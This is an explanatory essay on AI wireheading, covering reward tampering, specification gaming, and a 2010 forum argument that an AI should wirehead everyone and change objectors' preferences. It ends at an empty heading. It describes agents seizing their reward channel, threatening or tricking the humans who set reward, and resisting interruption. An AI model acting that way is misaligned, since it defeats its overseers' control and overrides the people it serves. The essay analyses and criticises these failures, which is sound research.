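# Would an AI Built to Maximize Value Choose Wireheading, and What Would That Show About Its Values?

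## What wireheading is and what the dispute is about

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly, without the achievements or events that normally cause it. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces the word to Larry Niven's science fiction novels, in which addicts run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains until they starve. The idea had a precedent in laboratory experiments of the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains. Writers on artificial intelligence later applied the word to machines.

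Four examples of wireheading recur in the literature. In the first, a person with an electrode in the right part of the brain feels pleasure without having done or received anything pleasant. The second is a drug such as heroin, which does something similar chemically. The third is a simulated life, such as the one in the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine". This is less direct, because the user enjoys friends and successes in the ordinary way, although they aren't real. In the fourth, a computer program has a task and a score that records how well the task is going, and it overwrites the score with the highest possible number instead of doing the task. The program need not feel anything for this to count as wireheading, since "reward" here means a number that a training procedure uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour.

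These cases stretch the word. *Wireheading*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives it a narrow sense and a wide one. The narrow sense is electrical stimulation of the brain for pleasure. The wide sense covers any way of getting "counterfeit utility", a good feeling that fails to realize what people value, so it includes cigarettes and gambling. The word "counterfeit" also implies that pleasure from such a source is worth less than pleasure from the usual sources, which is one of the points in dispute.

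### Self-wireheading and wireheading people

An AI could wirehead itself by tampering with its own reward, observations or utility function to get a higher score. It could also wirehead others by putting people, or new minds it creates, into a permanent state of directly induced pleasure. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, distinguishes between the two. An AI that set its own reward to the maximum might stop doing anything, though a powerful one might also act against anyone able to interrupt it. An AI with the goal "make humans happy" might instead give people large doses of heroin.

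*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes how self-wireheading could arise from ordinary learning. People send an agent a large reward when something about the world satisfies them, and the agent has to work out what it was. It might hypothesize that they liked the state of the world, or that they liked the sending of the reward. No observation can refute the second hypothesis, because the reward arrives in every case that supports the first. An agent that adopts the second hypothesis has an incentive to take over sending the reward. This closely parallels the case of the rats, but *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) points out that the parallel is exact only for agents that learn from a reward signal, since other agents have nothing that corresponds to the wire.

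Researchers have tried to tidy the vocabulary. Leo Gao's *Clarifying wireheading terminology* distinguishes four behaviours that people call by the one name:

- specification gaming, in which the agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not intend;
- tampering with the inputs to the reward function, for instance by interfering with a sensor;
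- changing the reward function itself;
- tampering with the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm, which is the only one that Gao would call wireheading.

Gao describes the last three as ways of not caring about the real world, and specification gaming as caring about it in the wrong way. Wireheading people, when nobody intended it, belongs with specification gaming because the AI changes the real world by altering people's brains.

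The dispute is mainly about wireheading people. Some writers hold that an AI built to create as much value as possible would wirehead everyone, and a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued in 2010 that it should. Others reply that ranking that outcome first would show that somebody had written the AI's values down wrongly.

In self-wireheading, an AI's score rises while the thing it tracked does not change. But an AI whose utility function counts only pleasure can fill the world with pleasure without malfunctioning. Its sensors and memory work, and it has brought about exactly what the function ranks highest. If the result is a disaster, the fault lies in the function. AISafety.info therefore classes this case as "outer misalignment", a mismatch between an AI's objective and the one its designers wanted. It classes self-wireheading the same way, and adds that some pure hedonists, who hold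 that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself, would disagree that the pleasure-filled world is a case of misalignment.

One act can involve both kinds of wireheading. If people's reports of satisfaction determine an AI's score, the AI can raise its score by drugging those people, thereby wireheading both them and itself.

### Three meanings of "utility"

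Much of the argument for wireheading everyone depends on the sentence "the AI maximizes utility", and the word "utility" has at least three meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used it for a measure of pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists typically use it for a measure of preference, so saying that one outcome has greater utility for an agent than another means only that the agent prefers it. Preferences need not be selfish or concern anybody's feelings. A father may prefer dying himself to letting his child die, and he feels nothing in the outcome that satisfies this preference.

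"Preference satisfaction" is also the name of a theory of wellbeing, according to which things go well for someone to the extent that what they want comes about. That is a substantive claim about people, and it could be false. The third meaning involves no such claim. A utility function, in the sense that matters for designing an AI, is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, by which an agent ranks its options. An agent that follows expected utility theory then chooses the act $A$ with the highest value of

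$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the number for that outcome. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to each, changes no choice. So the size of the number by itself has no meaning, and "very high utility" does not refer to a large amount of anything, felt or otherwise.

John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks the ambiguity of "utility" has done real damage. Economists use the word both for a person's wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, and they confuse the two. His main example is John Harsanyi, who defended reading such a function as a measure of how much things matter to a person, and gave as one reason that, "as its name shows, it is a utility function". Kenneth Arrow had already noted in 1951 that one could replace the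 numbers on such a scale with their squares and describe the same person as maximizing the expected value of the square root. Her behaviour would be the same, so it couldn't show which scale, if either, measured her welfare.

A person's choices may not reflect how pleasant or painful the options are. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have the same "decision utility", meaning their weight in the choice, but very different "experienced utility", meaning how using them feels.

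The same separation is easy to build into an AI. Suppose the AI can bring about either of two outcomes, and the people affected want the first.

| | Ordinary lives | Everyone wireheaded |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure (scale of 0 to 10) | 6 | 10 |
| What the people want | yes | no |
| Utility function $U$ | 1 | 0 |

An AI with the function $U$ brings about ordinary lives. This maximizes utility, since 1 is the highest value available, but pleasure is 6 when it could have been 10. If its designers had copied the pleasure row into the function, the AI would have wireheaded everyone and would also have maximized utility. So "this AI maximizes utility" does not imply "this AI maximizes pleasure", though the example doesn't show that $U$ is the better function. Inferring that an AI maximizes pleasure because it maximizes utility requires a further premise about what the numbers stand for, and hedonism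 is the obvious candidate.

### Endorsement and mis-specification

A utility function *endorses* wireheading if it ranks a wireheading outcome above every available alternative. A function could endorse wireheading while ranking it far below the life most people hope for, if the only available alternatives were extinction and endless torment.

Choosing an act that leads to wireheading also differs from endorsing wireheading. Suppose an AI's utility function assigns 10 to a flourishing world, 9 to a wireheaded one and 0 to extinction, and the AI's only route to the flourishing world carries a one-in-five risk of extinction. That route has an expected utility of 8 and certain wireheading has 9, so the AI wireheads everyone even though its function ranks flourishing first.

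A utility function is *mis-specified* if its ranking of outcomes does not match the values it was meant to express. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes a related idea. It compares a proxy reward function, which the agent optimizes, with a true reward function, and defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true function. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This definition takes the true function as given, whereas people in the wireheading dispute disagree about what should count as the true function.

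An AI's values can be judged by several standards. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes agents that do what someone instructs from agents that do what the person intends, and both from agents that track preferences or values. Three standards matter most here: the designers' intentions, people's preferences, and moral truth, if there is any. The first two can be criticized by the standard of the third because, as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes, instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences, the ones that people's choices and clicks suggest, are not enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats all preferences as evidence of people's values, useful as a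 proxy but unsuitable as the target. Moral truth can enter the formal theory of utility without any change to the mathematics. On a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Broome, a higher utility means that an outcome is objectively better, whatever anyone prefers.

Calling a function "wrong" because it endorses wireheading says very little unless one specifies the standard, since the same function can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Suppose that a team of convinced hedonists builds an AI whose function counts only pleasure, and that the function endorses wireheading everyone. The function is correct by the designers' intentions but mis-specified by the preferences of a population that objects. Whether it is correct by moral truth depends on whether hedonism is true. Suppose instead that the designers wanted people to have rich and varied lives and used "pleasure"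 as a rough stand-in. The function then fails to capture what they wanted, but if hedonism is true, it gives the right ranking by accident.

### Two attempts at a definition

Some authors have tried to define wireheading for both people and machines. Anja Heinisch proposed in 2012 that an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated from reality, and a substitute utility, calculated from its model of reality. An agent wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or seeks out such gaps. The definition covers a user of the experience machine, whose picture of her life scores well while her actual life does not, and a program that edits its own memory.

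In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) finds Heinisch's definition too general. He thinks it comes close to counting every instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimizes it. He considers an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. If the AI rewrites its reward counter, threatens the humans who set the reward, seizes the world's barometers or builds a small pressurized dome around each one, it is clearly wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has failed its makers badly, but Armstrong doubts that this is wireheading, because the pressure really has gone up everywhere. Heinisch's definition can still include this case if the AI's model leaves out which gases the air contains, so that an atmosphere nobody can breathe looks like a success.

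Armstrong instead defines wireheading in terms of the measuring system. An agent wireheads, relative to some implicit goal, if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving towards the goal, and the channel then no longer measures what it should. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. This definition works well for the barometer cases, but its boundary is vague, as Armstrong accepts. If the domes grow and merge until one covers the planet, at some point the AI is no longer wireheading. Teaching to the test usually doesn't count as wireheading, since teachers would drill pupils in skills and facts anyway.

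It is unclear how the criterion of size applies to wireheading people. Pleasure is a small part of a life, and if it is a gauge of how well the life is going, stimulating it directly looks like tampering with a narrow channel. But an AI that rebuilt every brain on Earth would be acting on the scale of the carbon dioxide case.

Heinisch's definition also faces a larger difficulty. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a goal, and that every case of it is a failure of alignment. He describes an AI that gets its reward when a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. This looks like wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers want the button pressed so that he will leave, then the same software, behaving in the same way, is doing what they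 wanted.

If "wireheading" means producing pleasure in a way that misses the goal, then "an AI that wireheads people has the wrong values" is true by definition, and a hedonist can accept it without changing her view. She will say that pleasure was the goal all along, so an AI that gives everyone permanent bliss has reached the goal and has not wireheaded anybody. The disagreement would remain under another name. The hedonist and her critics can disagree about the same outcome if the definition covers only how the pleasure is produced, not whether anything has gone wrong.

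## The argument for wireheading everyone and the reply that the values were set wrongly

In January 2010 a contributor to LessWrong who wrote as denisbider published a short post called "Welcome to Heaven". Readers of the forum often discussed what a "friendly" AI should do, meaning one powerful enough to remake the world and safe enough that people would want it to. Most of them took for granted that such an AI should not wirehead anybody. Denisbider thought they had offered no reason for this beyond a feeling that it "isn't what we want", and argued for the opposite view. The argument comes to five premises:

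1. Exploring the world and creating new things matter only for the enjoyment they give.
2. An AI that can rewire brains can produce this enjoyment directly, without any exploring or creating.
3. Direct production is the cheapest way to produce enjoyment of any kind.
4. Value adds up across beings, so the AI should make as many of them as its resources allow.
5. If people object, the AI can change their preferences, so the objection won't last.

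Denisbider concludes that the AI should turn all available resources into as many beings as possible and keep each of them in permanent, maximal enjoyment. Under this plan, people who would rather keep living ordinary lives would not get to, because the surroundings they need would use resources that could support more creatures in bliss.

Denisbider also tries to explain why the idea repels people. Today, the argument goes, anyone who gives up exploring and creating for pleasure soon suffers for it, so people are right to be wary of pleasure. Once an AI keeps everybody safe, that wariness is only a habit. This is partly right, since much of the case against heroin concerns what it does to the rest of a user's life. But explaining where a value came from doesn't show that people have stopped holding it. Pleasure itself evolved because it steered animals towards things like food and mates,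 and an AI that supplied everything would make that function obsolete too. The love of pleasure would therefore also be discredited if losing its original use were enough to discredit the love of discovery.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about technology, and a critic can grant both. The argument doesn't need premise 5. If only enjoyment counts, an objection matters only because the objector is displeased, and bliss would end that displeasure even if the AI didn't change what the person wanted.

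Premise 1 is too narrow to support the conclusion. Denisbider lists three sources of meaning in life (exploring, creating and pleasure) and leaves out friendship, freedom and honesty. The argument for wireheading needs the general claim that only enjoyment has value, which is hedonism. The post offers little support for this claim. Denisbider points out that exploring and creating come with an enjoyable mental process, and infers that this process is all we get from them.

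Premise 4 determines the scale of the project. One commenter observed that the conclusion follows only for an altruist who adds up pleasure across beings, counts nothing else, and thinks creating a new being can make up for the death of an old one. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would reject at least one of these. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) discusses many "free variables" in such theories, on which people's intuitions conflict. For example, a theory can add pleasure across beings or average it. An AI that maximized average pleasure would still wirehead, but a single blissful mind would score as high as a trillion.

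If premises 3 and 4 hold, "everyone" probably doesn't include anybody now alive. Much of the human brain has nothing to do with pleasure, and the brain uses a lot of energy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers several ways in which digital minds could get more benefit than humans from the same resources. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an unstoppable genie that will enforce, literally and throughout the universe, whatever moral principles a person gives it. Given hedonistic utilitarianism, the genie fills the universe with identical copies of the smallest possible mind, each having the most pleasurable possible experience in an endless loop.

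The outcome also depends on how the designers define pleasure. Neuroscientists whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite describe pleasure as a "gloss" that certain regions of the brain add to a sensation. An AI built to maximize pleasure in this human sense might keep people alive and add as much gloss as possible to the experience of lying still on the ground. If the designers define pleasure more broadly, as anything that works as a reward signal, the AI could make trillions of tiny programs that each increase a number as far as possible. Those programs need not feel anything. A hedonist would have to call a goal based on the broader definition mis-specified, so someone can believe that pleasure is the only good and still think an AI that endorsed a form of wireheading had the wrong values.

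### The AI as a means to people's goals

A commenter answered denisbider by setting friendliness aside and treating the AI as a tool that people build to achieve their goals. If the builders value understanding and exploration as well as pleasure, the world with the most pleasure may not be the one they value most. In that case, a utility function that ranks it first fails to express their values, and they have no reason to build an AI that acts on it. The commenter added that even if the builders would value that world once it existed, they have to decide by what they value now. This answers premise 5, at least as a reason for building the AI.

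Someone who gives this reply can accept that wireheading is possible, that it feels wonderful, and that the wireheaded world contains more pleasure than any other. The reply depends only on the idea that an AI should serve its makers' goals and the factual claim that people would rank some other available world higher.

A utility function can easily fail to express its makers' values, even when they have only one value in mind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to find a utility function that expresses this. John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes how some attempts could fail. An AI with the goal "make us smile" might paralyse people's faces into smiles. If the programmer forbids it to interfere with facial muscles, it can stimulate the part of the brain that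 controls them. The goal "make us happy" could lead the AI to put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and create a permanent "bliss loop". We don't need to settle what happiness is to see that the programmer didn't want any of these outcomes.

### Whether people value more than pleasure

The factual claim usually rests on *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and might be more fun than research. He said he would therefore make sure never to take them, which seemed to surprise Stock.

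He argues that a result of an action need not be the reason for it. Someone who gets a headache while writing a blog post may take an ibuprofen. The pill reduces the pain, but it has other consequences too, and the relief need not be the most important reason for taking it. Similarly, happiness may accompany nearly everything people choose without being the only thing they choose it for. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that no other consequence ever counts. He admits that moralists have often gone wrong by caring about other things, as with laws against oral sex, but he thinks this shows only that they were wrong in those cases.

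Yudkowsky thinks experience matters. He sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody will see. He thinks a discovery has its full value only when somebody really makes it and takes joy in it. He would refuse to enter a simulated world of mindless companions even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. He also cares whether people reached a happy state by their own efforts or because an outside power steered them there.

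This one man's report of his own values is enough to refute the claim that nobody values anything except pleasure, but it can't show how common such values are. Muehlhauser and Helm make the wider claim that "our intuitive negative reaction" to worlds of maximal pleasure suggests that we value other things too. In a forum discussion of the chapter, *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, a reader asked for a citation to somebody who thinks such a world less than ideal, or who says that most people think so. The sentence in the published version has none. The example, a universe of identical tiny minds, also eliminates humanity and all variety. Someone who recoils from it may be recoiling from the extinction, and might feel differently about a world in which the same people were alive and in bliss.

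A wirehead advocate in the 2010 discussion doubted that people value exploration at all. The advocate argued that the brain just responds to the thought of exploring with a sort of "yay", that people know what they value only through such feelings, and that we might as well make the brain respond that way all the time. Another commenter replied that if he were about to fall off a cliff, he would want somebody to pull him back, not alter his brain so that he believed he was safe while he fell to his death. His desire is about his body and the cliff, so only something that happens outside his mind can satisfy it. That seems right, and it shows that the feeling that signals a desire is different from the thing desired. It doesn't show that wireheading is always a mistake, and the same commenter said he would accept wireheading in a world where nothing he did could make any difference.

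A more serious objection is consistent with everything Yudkowsky reports. One reader of the essay argued that a person can coherently refuse the pill, because of how her psychology works, even when she should take it because her life would go better. The essay refutes a theory about what people want, but hedonism is a theory about what is good for them, so it can be true even if many people want something else. The mis-specification reply also still holds, provided that the standard for correct values is what people want.

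Even by that standard, though, valuing more than pleasure may not be enough to rule wireheading out. On the scale where an ordinary life has 6 units of pleasure and a wireheaded one has 10, suppose friendships and discoveries add another 5 to the ordinary life. It is then worth 11 units, one more than the wireheaded life. But suppose the resources for 1,000 ordinary lives would support a million minimal minds in bliss, each worth 10 units. The totals are then 11,000 and 10,000,000, so the function ranks wireheading higher even though other goods make up nearly half the value of an ordinary life. To reverse the ranking, the other goods in each life would have to be worth more than 9,994 units. So premises 3 and 4 can support the conclusion even if premise 1 is false. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* makes a related point about beings that turn resources into welfare very efficiently,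 which philosophers call utility monsters. Most reasonable moral views, including non-utilitarian ones, are susceptible to the problem in some degree.

Someone who values both pleasure and discovery therefore also needs to reject adding up value without limit. The designers could average value over lives or give priority to people who already exist. They could also let the value of extra pleasure level off, as one commenter thought his own might. If people's values have such a limit, a value function that omits it is misspecified even if it includes every item on Yudkowsky's list.

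### The charge of circularity

Another commenter complained that the reply assumes that what is valuable is what we value, which nobody on the forum had defended. The assumption seems to fail in some cases. A person with an unusually wired brain might value agony, but the agony would still be bad. If someone built machines that wanted only paperclips, and the machines came to outnumber humans, that would hardly make paperclips valuable.

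Some arguments against wireheading are circular. A critic might call a function wrong because it endorses wireheading, then say wireheading is bad because only a wrong function would endorse it. Other arguments are circular because they define wireheading as a failure. LessWrong's wiki defines it this way, but it also gives an independent objection, that a civilization of wireheads tended by robots would have no art, love or scientific discovery.

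To avoid circular reasoning, the critic needs a standard fixed before anyone knew how the function would rank wireheading. Engineers routinely use such standards. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants a system to perform, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. For instance, predicting the next word of a text is a powerful but imperfect proxy for giving a sensible response to any prompt. Researchers at DeepMind compare specification gaming to the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and found that his food did too. Midas already wanted to be able to eat when he made the wish, so we can tell the wish was bad without a theory of the value of gold.

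For wireheading, designers could ask people to rank a range of neutrally described futures, some of them wireheaded, and record the answers before testing the utility function. If people rank the wireheaded futures below the alternatives and the function ranks one of them first, the function is mis-specified by this standard. If people also rank a wireheaded future first, the function passes and the critic is wrong, so the charge of mis-specification is not true merely by definition. The critic has to accept the result, and can't say afterwards that people who chose bliss had failed to express their true values. A hedonist who accepted the test can't dismiss a vote against bliss either, although both might argue in advance for asking what people would want if they were better informed.

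A standard also needs a definition of what it measures. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, points out that defining "good" in terms of itself is circular, so a theory must give it some other content. Classical utilitarians use pleasure, and reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards, uses the reward signal. She concludes from this parallel that such an AI is akin to a hedonistic utilitarian, which goes too far because designers can attach reward to anything they can measure, including work that nobody enjoys. But her demand for content also applies to the critic. An AI can't use "Do what we value" to rank outcomes until somebody specifies who "we" are and how to find out what they value.

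It is unclear who "we" refers to in the claim that we don't want wireheading. One commenter remarked that if it means all of humanity, denisbider's own view refutes the claim. Another said he would like to be a wirehead but did not want to impose it on others. A standard based on people's values may therefore permit wireheading for those who want it but rule out a function that imposes it on everyone. It would also rule out a function that kept willing people from wireheading, unless other people's wishes outweighed theirs.

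How much the reply shows depends on whether values depend on attitudes. If they do, and people have no higher standard than what they care about, then a function that departs from people's values is wrong in the only way a function could be. This view needs an answer to the agony and paperclip cases, and a comment in the 2010 discussion suggests one. Suppose a person's favourite colour is red and she coins a word for it. If she later comes to prefer purple, the word still refers to red. "Valuable" might similarly refer to the things people care about now, such as friendship and the absence of agony. Its meaning would then stay the same even if new machines wanted other things or an AI altered people's preferences.

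If values don't depend on attitudes, a whole population could be mistaken about wireheading. In *Hedonic Value*, Rachels (1998) argues that pleasant experiences are pleasant in themselves, whatever desires or feelings accompany them, and that their moral importance doesn't derive from those attitudes. On his view, even the pleasure of people who don't yet exist matters. A function that ignored the population's wishes could then be mis-specified by their standard and still be morally right. But denisbider's argument also requires hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good, and this needs separate support. It doesn't follow from the claim that all pleasure is good in some way, or from the claim that value doesn't depend on what people want. Knowledge and friendship might also be good independently of attitudes, and in that case an AI that wireheaded everyone could be doing wrong even if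 everyone had asked for it.

### Endorsement as evidence of error

An AI's designers won't know for certain which standard is right or whether the AI's utility function meets it, but they can still treat an endorsement of wireheading as evidence. Its strength depends on a few probabilities. The numbers below are illustrative and don't estimate those probabilities for any real system.

Let the chance that the specification is wrong be 0.5, and let a wrong specification have a 0.3 chance of endorsing wireheading. A correct one endorses wireheading exactly when wireheading really is the best available outcome. Suppose the designers think there is a 0.05 chance of that. If the function then endorses wireheading, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the specification is wrong as

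$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.86.$$

The probability that the specification is wrong, given that it endorses wireheading, is a fraction. The numerator is the chance that the specification is wrong and endorses wireheading. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the specification is correct and endorses wireheading. This second chance grows as the designers become more confident that wireheading is best. If they think it likely enough, the endorsement becomes evidence that the specification is correct.

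| Chance that wireheading is really best | Chance of error if the function endorses it | Chance of error if the function does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.64 |

If the starting probability that wireheading is best is 0.3, a wrongly specified function is as likely to endorse it as a correct one, so the endorsement gives the designers no evidence either way. At 0.6, the endorsement is a reason to trust the function more. A critic who starts at 0.05 and a hedonist who starts at 0.6 can therefore see the same AI endorse wireheading, and the critic will trust the function less while the hedonist trusts it more, without either making a mistake in reasoning. The critic's argument isn't circular, because the low starting probability is an openly stated assumption and may have good support. But the endorsement can't serve as an argument against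 hedonism, since it counts against the function only if one already thinks wireheading is unlikely to be best.

A value function's failure to endorse wireheading is only weak evidence that it was specified correctly. Even if a correct specification had only a 0.05 chance of endorsing wireheading, this evidence would lower the chance of error only from 0.5 to 0.42, because 70 per cent of wrong specifications wouldn't endorse it either. There are many ways to get an AI's values wrong that have nothing to do with bliss. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that an AI with the goal of minimizing human suffering would find a way to kill all humans painlessly, and that AI would pass a test for wireheading.

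The test provides stronger evidence when the designers suspect a particular fault. If they had used reported happiness as a stand-in for a good life, a wrong specification might endorse wireheading with a chance of 0.8 instead of 0.3. If the chance for a correct specification was still 0.05, an endorsement would raise the chance of error to 0.94, and a rejection would lower it to 0.17. The designers would lose this evidence if they added a rule that gave every wireheaded outcome the lowest possible value. As long as some other outcome was available, the function would then pass the test whatever else was wrong with it.

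## Whether the endorsement could be correct

An AI's endorsement of wireheading counts against its utility function only if wireheading was already unlikely to be the best outcome. Hedonists dispute that it was unlikely, and some do so without relying on how appealing a blissful world sounds. They concede that hedonism clashes with most people's moral intuitions, but argue that those intuitions don't deserve much trust.

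### What introspection can establish

Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. When two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong.
2. People disagree very widely about moral questions, so a great many moral beliefs are false.
3. Where error is that common, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process.
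4. The processes behind most moral beliefs aren't reliable, since they produced all this error.
5. Introspection of our own experience is reliable, and through it we learn that pleasure is good.
6. So we should give up every moral belief except that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it.

One of Sinhababu's examples of moral disagreement comes from the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors. Nobody in the poem thinks the killings worth avenging, and Homer's audience could accept them as part of a happy ending. Much of the ancient world also believed in duties to commit genocide. If so many people have been that wrong about morality, each of us has some reason to distrust our own moral judgement.

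Sinhababu uses "introspection" to mean attending to an experience to find out what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that her experience of yellow is bright, and he thinks someone enjoying a meal can notice in the same way that her pleasure is good. He reports that when he doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant and becomes convinced again. He also thinks the belief that pleasure is good survives evolutionary explanations that undermine other moral beliefs. Animals that misread their own experiences would have formed false beliefs about their surroundings and died, so natural selection favoured accuracy about experience. There is no obvious reason it would have favoured accuracy about duty or achievement.

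Sinhababu's argument assumes that value is independent of attitudes. If value depends on what people care about, two people who care about different things needn't be making a mistake, and the first step fails. The conclusion is also tentative. Sinhababu says we should doubt other goods, not deny them, and his *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2022) concludes that pleasure is "probably" the only good thing. Even "probably" is hard to justify. If one room in a house is lit and the rest are dark, we can see what the lit room contains, but we can't conclude that the others are empty. He could answer that people don't normally believe in things they have no evidence for. But an AI that wireheaded everyone would go further than disbelief, because it would risk losing every other good that might exist.

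Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), attacks the claim about introspection. He grants for the sake of argument that we have direct access to our experiences and that pleasure has a distinctive feel. He argues that if goodness is something beyond the natural world, in which he includes experiences, then direct access to pleasure is only access to one more natural thing. Even if eating bricks were good instead, pleasure would feel the same and we would hold the same beliefs. If goodness is a natural property, we still have to work out which one, and knowing how pleasure feels doesn't tell us that the word "good" refers to it.

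Sinhababu takes the second view and compares the discovery that goodness is pleasure to the discovery that water is H₂O. He connects goodness to pleasure through a theory of moral feelings, on which something is good if pleasant feelings such as hope and delight represent it accurately for every possible being that has them. He argues that because those beings would differ enormously in what pleases them, their pleasant feelings could all be accurate only about something that resembles the feelings themselves, which is pleasure. This may be true, but nobody discovers it by introspecting on the taste of a meal. The theory also has to explain why a parent's hope that her sick child will live is accurate only about pleasure, when she seems to be hoping for the child's survival. The case for hedonism then depends on a disputed theory of what feelings represent, and introspection no longer gives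 it a clear advantage over other moral views.

Defenders of this kind of hedonism often appeal to extreme cases. Qualia Computing's *Thoughts on the ‘Is-Ought Problem’ from a Qualia Realist Point of View* recommends considering the bliss of the drug MDMA and the pain of kidney stones. Carlsmith agrees that our convictions about pleasure and pain are unusually strong, and doubts only that they come from a source with special access to moral truth.

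Even if the argument from introspection succeeds, it doesn't by itself justify wireheading anybody. Carlsmith imagines Phoebe, a physicist who has formally refused to enter an experience machine. An altruist drugs her and puts her in one anyway, and there she has more pleasure, a simulated family and false theories of physics. A witness judges that the altruist has wronged her by overriding her refusal. Sinhababu's argument implies that the witness should give up this judgement because it comes from an unreliable process. But Sinhababu accepts that obligations could conceivably outweigh good results, though he sees no evidence that they do. So someone can believe that pleasure is the only good and still think that the altruist, or an AI in his place, acts wrongly.

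### Habits from a dangerous world

Denisbider treated people's wariness of pleasure as a habit from a more dangerous world, and a hedonist can say the same of their attachment to achievement. Knowledge, strength and skill helped our ancestors survive, and those who enjoyed acquiring them for their own sake acquired more. People may therefore treat achievement as good in itself when it was only ever useful. They may also find it hard to believe, even in a thought experiment, that a life of pure pleasure would have no bad consequences.

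The evolutionary origin of our values is a good reason to discount a quick recoil from wireheading, but a weaker reason to discount a value that survives reflection. If things are good because people care about them, it doesn't matter how people came to care. If things are good regardless of what anyone cares about, that origin does cast some doubt on people's judgement. But the love of pleasure evolved too, so a hedonist who wants to exempt it from the same doubt has to say that we have some other way of knowing pleasure is good, which brings back the argument from introspection.

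### Whether people value the world or their feelings about it

In "Why No Wireheading?" (2011), the LessWrong contributor muflax collected every argument against wireheading they could find and found none of them plausible. Muflax asked what it could mean to value something outside one's own mind, and compared such talk to claims of feeling the presence of the Holy Ghost, in which a person senses something and attaches a very specific explanation to it without support. Muflax preferred the simpler account that people predict which actions will bring rewarding feelings, try them, and drop the ones that don't. If muflax wanted something and getting it brought no such feeling, muflax would conclude that the prediction had been bad, rather than take the wanting as evidence that the thing had value of its own.

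This account confuses what guides a choice with what the choice is for. One reply to muflax described an imaginary machine that predicts how many paperclips each action would produce and takes the action with the highest prediction. The machine could edit its own model of the world so that it predicts an astronomical number, but its present model correctly implies that the edit would produce no paperclips, so that action gets a low score. The machine uses a prediction inside itself to choose actions for their effect on paperclips outside it. People could work similarly, with a feeling about a possible future steering them towards the future itself.

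Muflax's test also fails for goals whose results the person will not live to experience. A father who would rather die than let his child die wants the child to survive, even though he expects no rewarding feeling from that outcome.

Valuing a feeling is no less mysterious than valuing a state of the world because, as another reader pointed out, a brain in bliss is also a state of the world. So doubts about how anyone could value such states don't make pleasure the default goal.

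Muflax makes a stronger point in asking how people would know if they were wrong about their own values. People do misreport why they act. Wanting something and enjoying it are also separable brain processes, so neither a craving nor a pleasant feeling reliably shows what a person values. This uncertainty applies equally to people who say they would love to be wireheads and people who say they would hate it.

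Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes another way for a hedonist to discount a refusal. He compares a brain to an electorate in which groups of neurons push for different actions and the largest coalition decides. When someone turns down bliss, a hedonist can say that the neurons that would have enjoyed it were outvoted but still count. Tomasik imagines a person who refuses a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, although her neurons would, on the whole, accept the trade. His intuition is that nobody should force her. Outsiders may judge her interests less accurately than she does, and the power to override people's choices invites abuse. An AI that could read brains very well might judge her interests accurately enough, but the danger of abuse would then be greater.

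### Complex values with a simple result

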